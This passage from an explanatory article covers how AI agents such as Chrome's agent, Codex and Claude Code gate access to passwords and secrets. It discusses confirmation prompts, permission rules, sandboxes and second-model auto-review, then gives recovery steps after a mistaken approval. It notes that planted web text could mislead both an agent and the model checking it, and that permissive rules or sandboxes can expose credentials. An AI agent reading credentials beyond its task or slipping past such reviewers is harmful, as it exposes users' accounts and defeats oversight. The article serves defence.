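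Chrome's agent, built on Google's Gemini models, has a similar rule for passwords. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the agent needs the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in to a website with a saved password, and that the model has no direct access to the passwords. The agent also needs confirmation before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks. The wording is weaker for purchases and messages, where the agent "will try to pause".

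Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. A separate check decides which sites are relevant without seeing text from web pages, which could mislead it. The full design distinguishes between sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type, so that data from one site can't end up on any arbitrary site. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second group.

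The confirmation appears when Chrome signs in to a website, so a user who is already logged in there won't see it. It also covers only Chrome's own agent. A script that has the store key can decrypt the same saved passwords without a Chrome sign-in.

### Asking less often

The remaining method is to reduce the number of requests the user has to review, most simply through standing rules. OpenAI publishes examples from its own settings that let Codex run certain commands without asking, such as those for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

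Rules like these need care when secrets are involved. One of OpenAI's examples allows `kubectl get` for debugging. The command only reads information from Kubernetes, a system that runs applications on groups of servers. But Kubernetes also stores passwords and tokens, and the command can display them if the user's account has permission to read them. A rule written to prevent damage can therefore expose secrets, as can people's tendency to be more relaxed about read-only requests.

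Another way is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to go outside. This removes most routine requests, such as those to edit project files or run tests. It works well if the sandbox excludes the user's credentials. Otherwise, the agent can read them without asking, and the user is no safer.

The May 2026 survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compared 59 academic papers with 21 products in use that April. Sixteen of the products let users set boundaries, 15 asked users to approve actions, and 14 let them write rules. None of these mechanisms combined strong protection with little effort for the user. Approving every sensitive action protects well but can interrupt a single coding task dozens of times. "Always allow" saves effort, but the agent's permissions then tend to grow and rarely shrink. Of the products, only Cursor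 and OpenClaw had any way to narrow them again.

The survey ranks the mechanisms by judgement rather than measurement and includes no user study. Its description of the trade-off still fits what Salerno and colleagues heard from developers and what Kodathala and colleagues found in their simulations.

According to the survey, the only principled solution is to screen requests by risk and show the user only the dangerous ones. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS prevented every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. The survey reported "zero production adoption" of such screening.

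That claim no longer holds, because Codex and Claude Code, two of the products the survey names, now have automatic review. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI described using Codex's Auto-review for requests to leave the sandbox. Codex sends the planned action and recent context to a second agent, which approves low-risk actions and can approve high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorised them. Other risky actions still stop. Claude Code has had automatic review by default since August, and Copilot has a similar assisted mode.

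Chrome's design may also weaken the survey's finding that none of the 21 products compared each action with the user's original request, an approach the survey calls intent anchoring. Parker describes almost the same approach in Chrome, where a separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. But Google was still preparing the feature for release in December 2025, and Chrome's agent may not have been among the products surveyed.

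The survey's objection to this kind of screening still matters, because planted text that can mislead the agent might also mislead the model that checks it. Google tries to avoid this by showing the checking model only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content. OpenAI's reviewer also gets recent context, which helps it judge what the user wanted but could include planted text.

Predicting what a user would approve is also different from deciding what they should approve. The survey cites a system that predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. This can save users clicks, but a system that perfectly predicted the decisions of Anthropic's testers would have approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic's automatic review, which judged the commands themselves, did much better.

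Neither company's screening covers security dialogs. If a second model approves the export script, the Keychain dialog may be the first request the user sees. They may take it for a formality because everything before it went through automatically.

### After a mistaken approval

A user who realises they clicked Allow too quickly should first stop whatever received the secret. That may mean ending the agent's session and any script it left running. With 1Password for Claude, closing Claude's group of browser tabs ends its control of the browser. Locking 1Password blocks all processes from accessing the shared .env file.

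The next step is to remove the grant, which doesn't affect secrets already released but keeps the same request from succeeding again unnoticed. If the user chose Always Allow for a Keychain item, this means removing the program from the item's access control list. Codex users can remove a website from the allowed list, and Claude users can disconnect 1Password in the Claude app's settings.

Disconnecting 1Password stops Claude from getting more logins, but websites control their own sessions, so the dashboard may still accept the cookie from the last login. Many websites have an option to sign out on all devices, which makes copied cookies useless. Changing the password does this on only some websites, so it's safer to do both.

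The user then has to change every password that the approval exposed. If a broker logged in for the agent, there may be none to change, because the agent never had the password. If the approval released a single Keychain item, there is one. If it released the key to a browser's password store, the user has to change all the saved passwords, starting with the one for the main email account.

API keys and tokens, including old ones, also need replacing. 1Password advises developers to replace any secret they move from a plain file into its vault, since moving it doesn't remove the copies in the project's version history or in a coding agent's memory.

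On a work computer, the security team should hear about it early. Elastic's *Keychain Password Retrieval via Command Line*, a guide for security teams, recommends disconnecting the Mac from the network, reviewing the Keychain's access logs and changing all potentially exposed passwords, including those for Wi-Fi. The guide, which Elastic drafted with AI and then reviewed, assumes an attacker is involved, so a team may not need every step if an agent was only trying to export some figures. It also lists developer tools and backup software among the harmless causes of such an alert. The logs can help tell these cases apart, but they won't show what a program did with the key afterwards.

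A copied store key stays compromised, and it can also decrypt passwords that the user later saves in the same browser. After changing all 200 passwords, the user should keep the new ones somewhere else, such as a separate password manager, at least until the browser has a new key. Replacing the key makes the browser's existing saved data unreadable, so the user first needs another copy of anything they want to keep.
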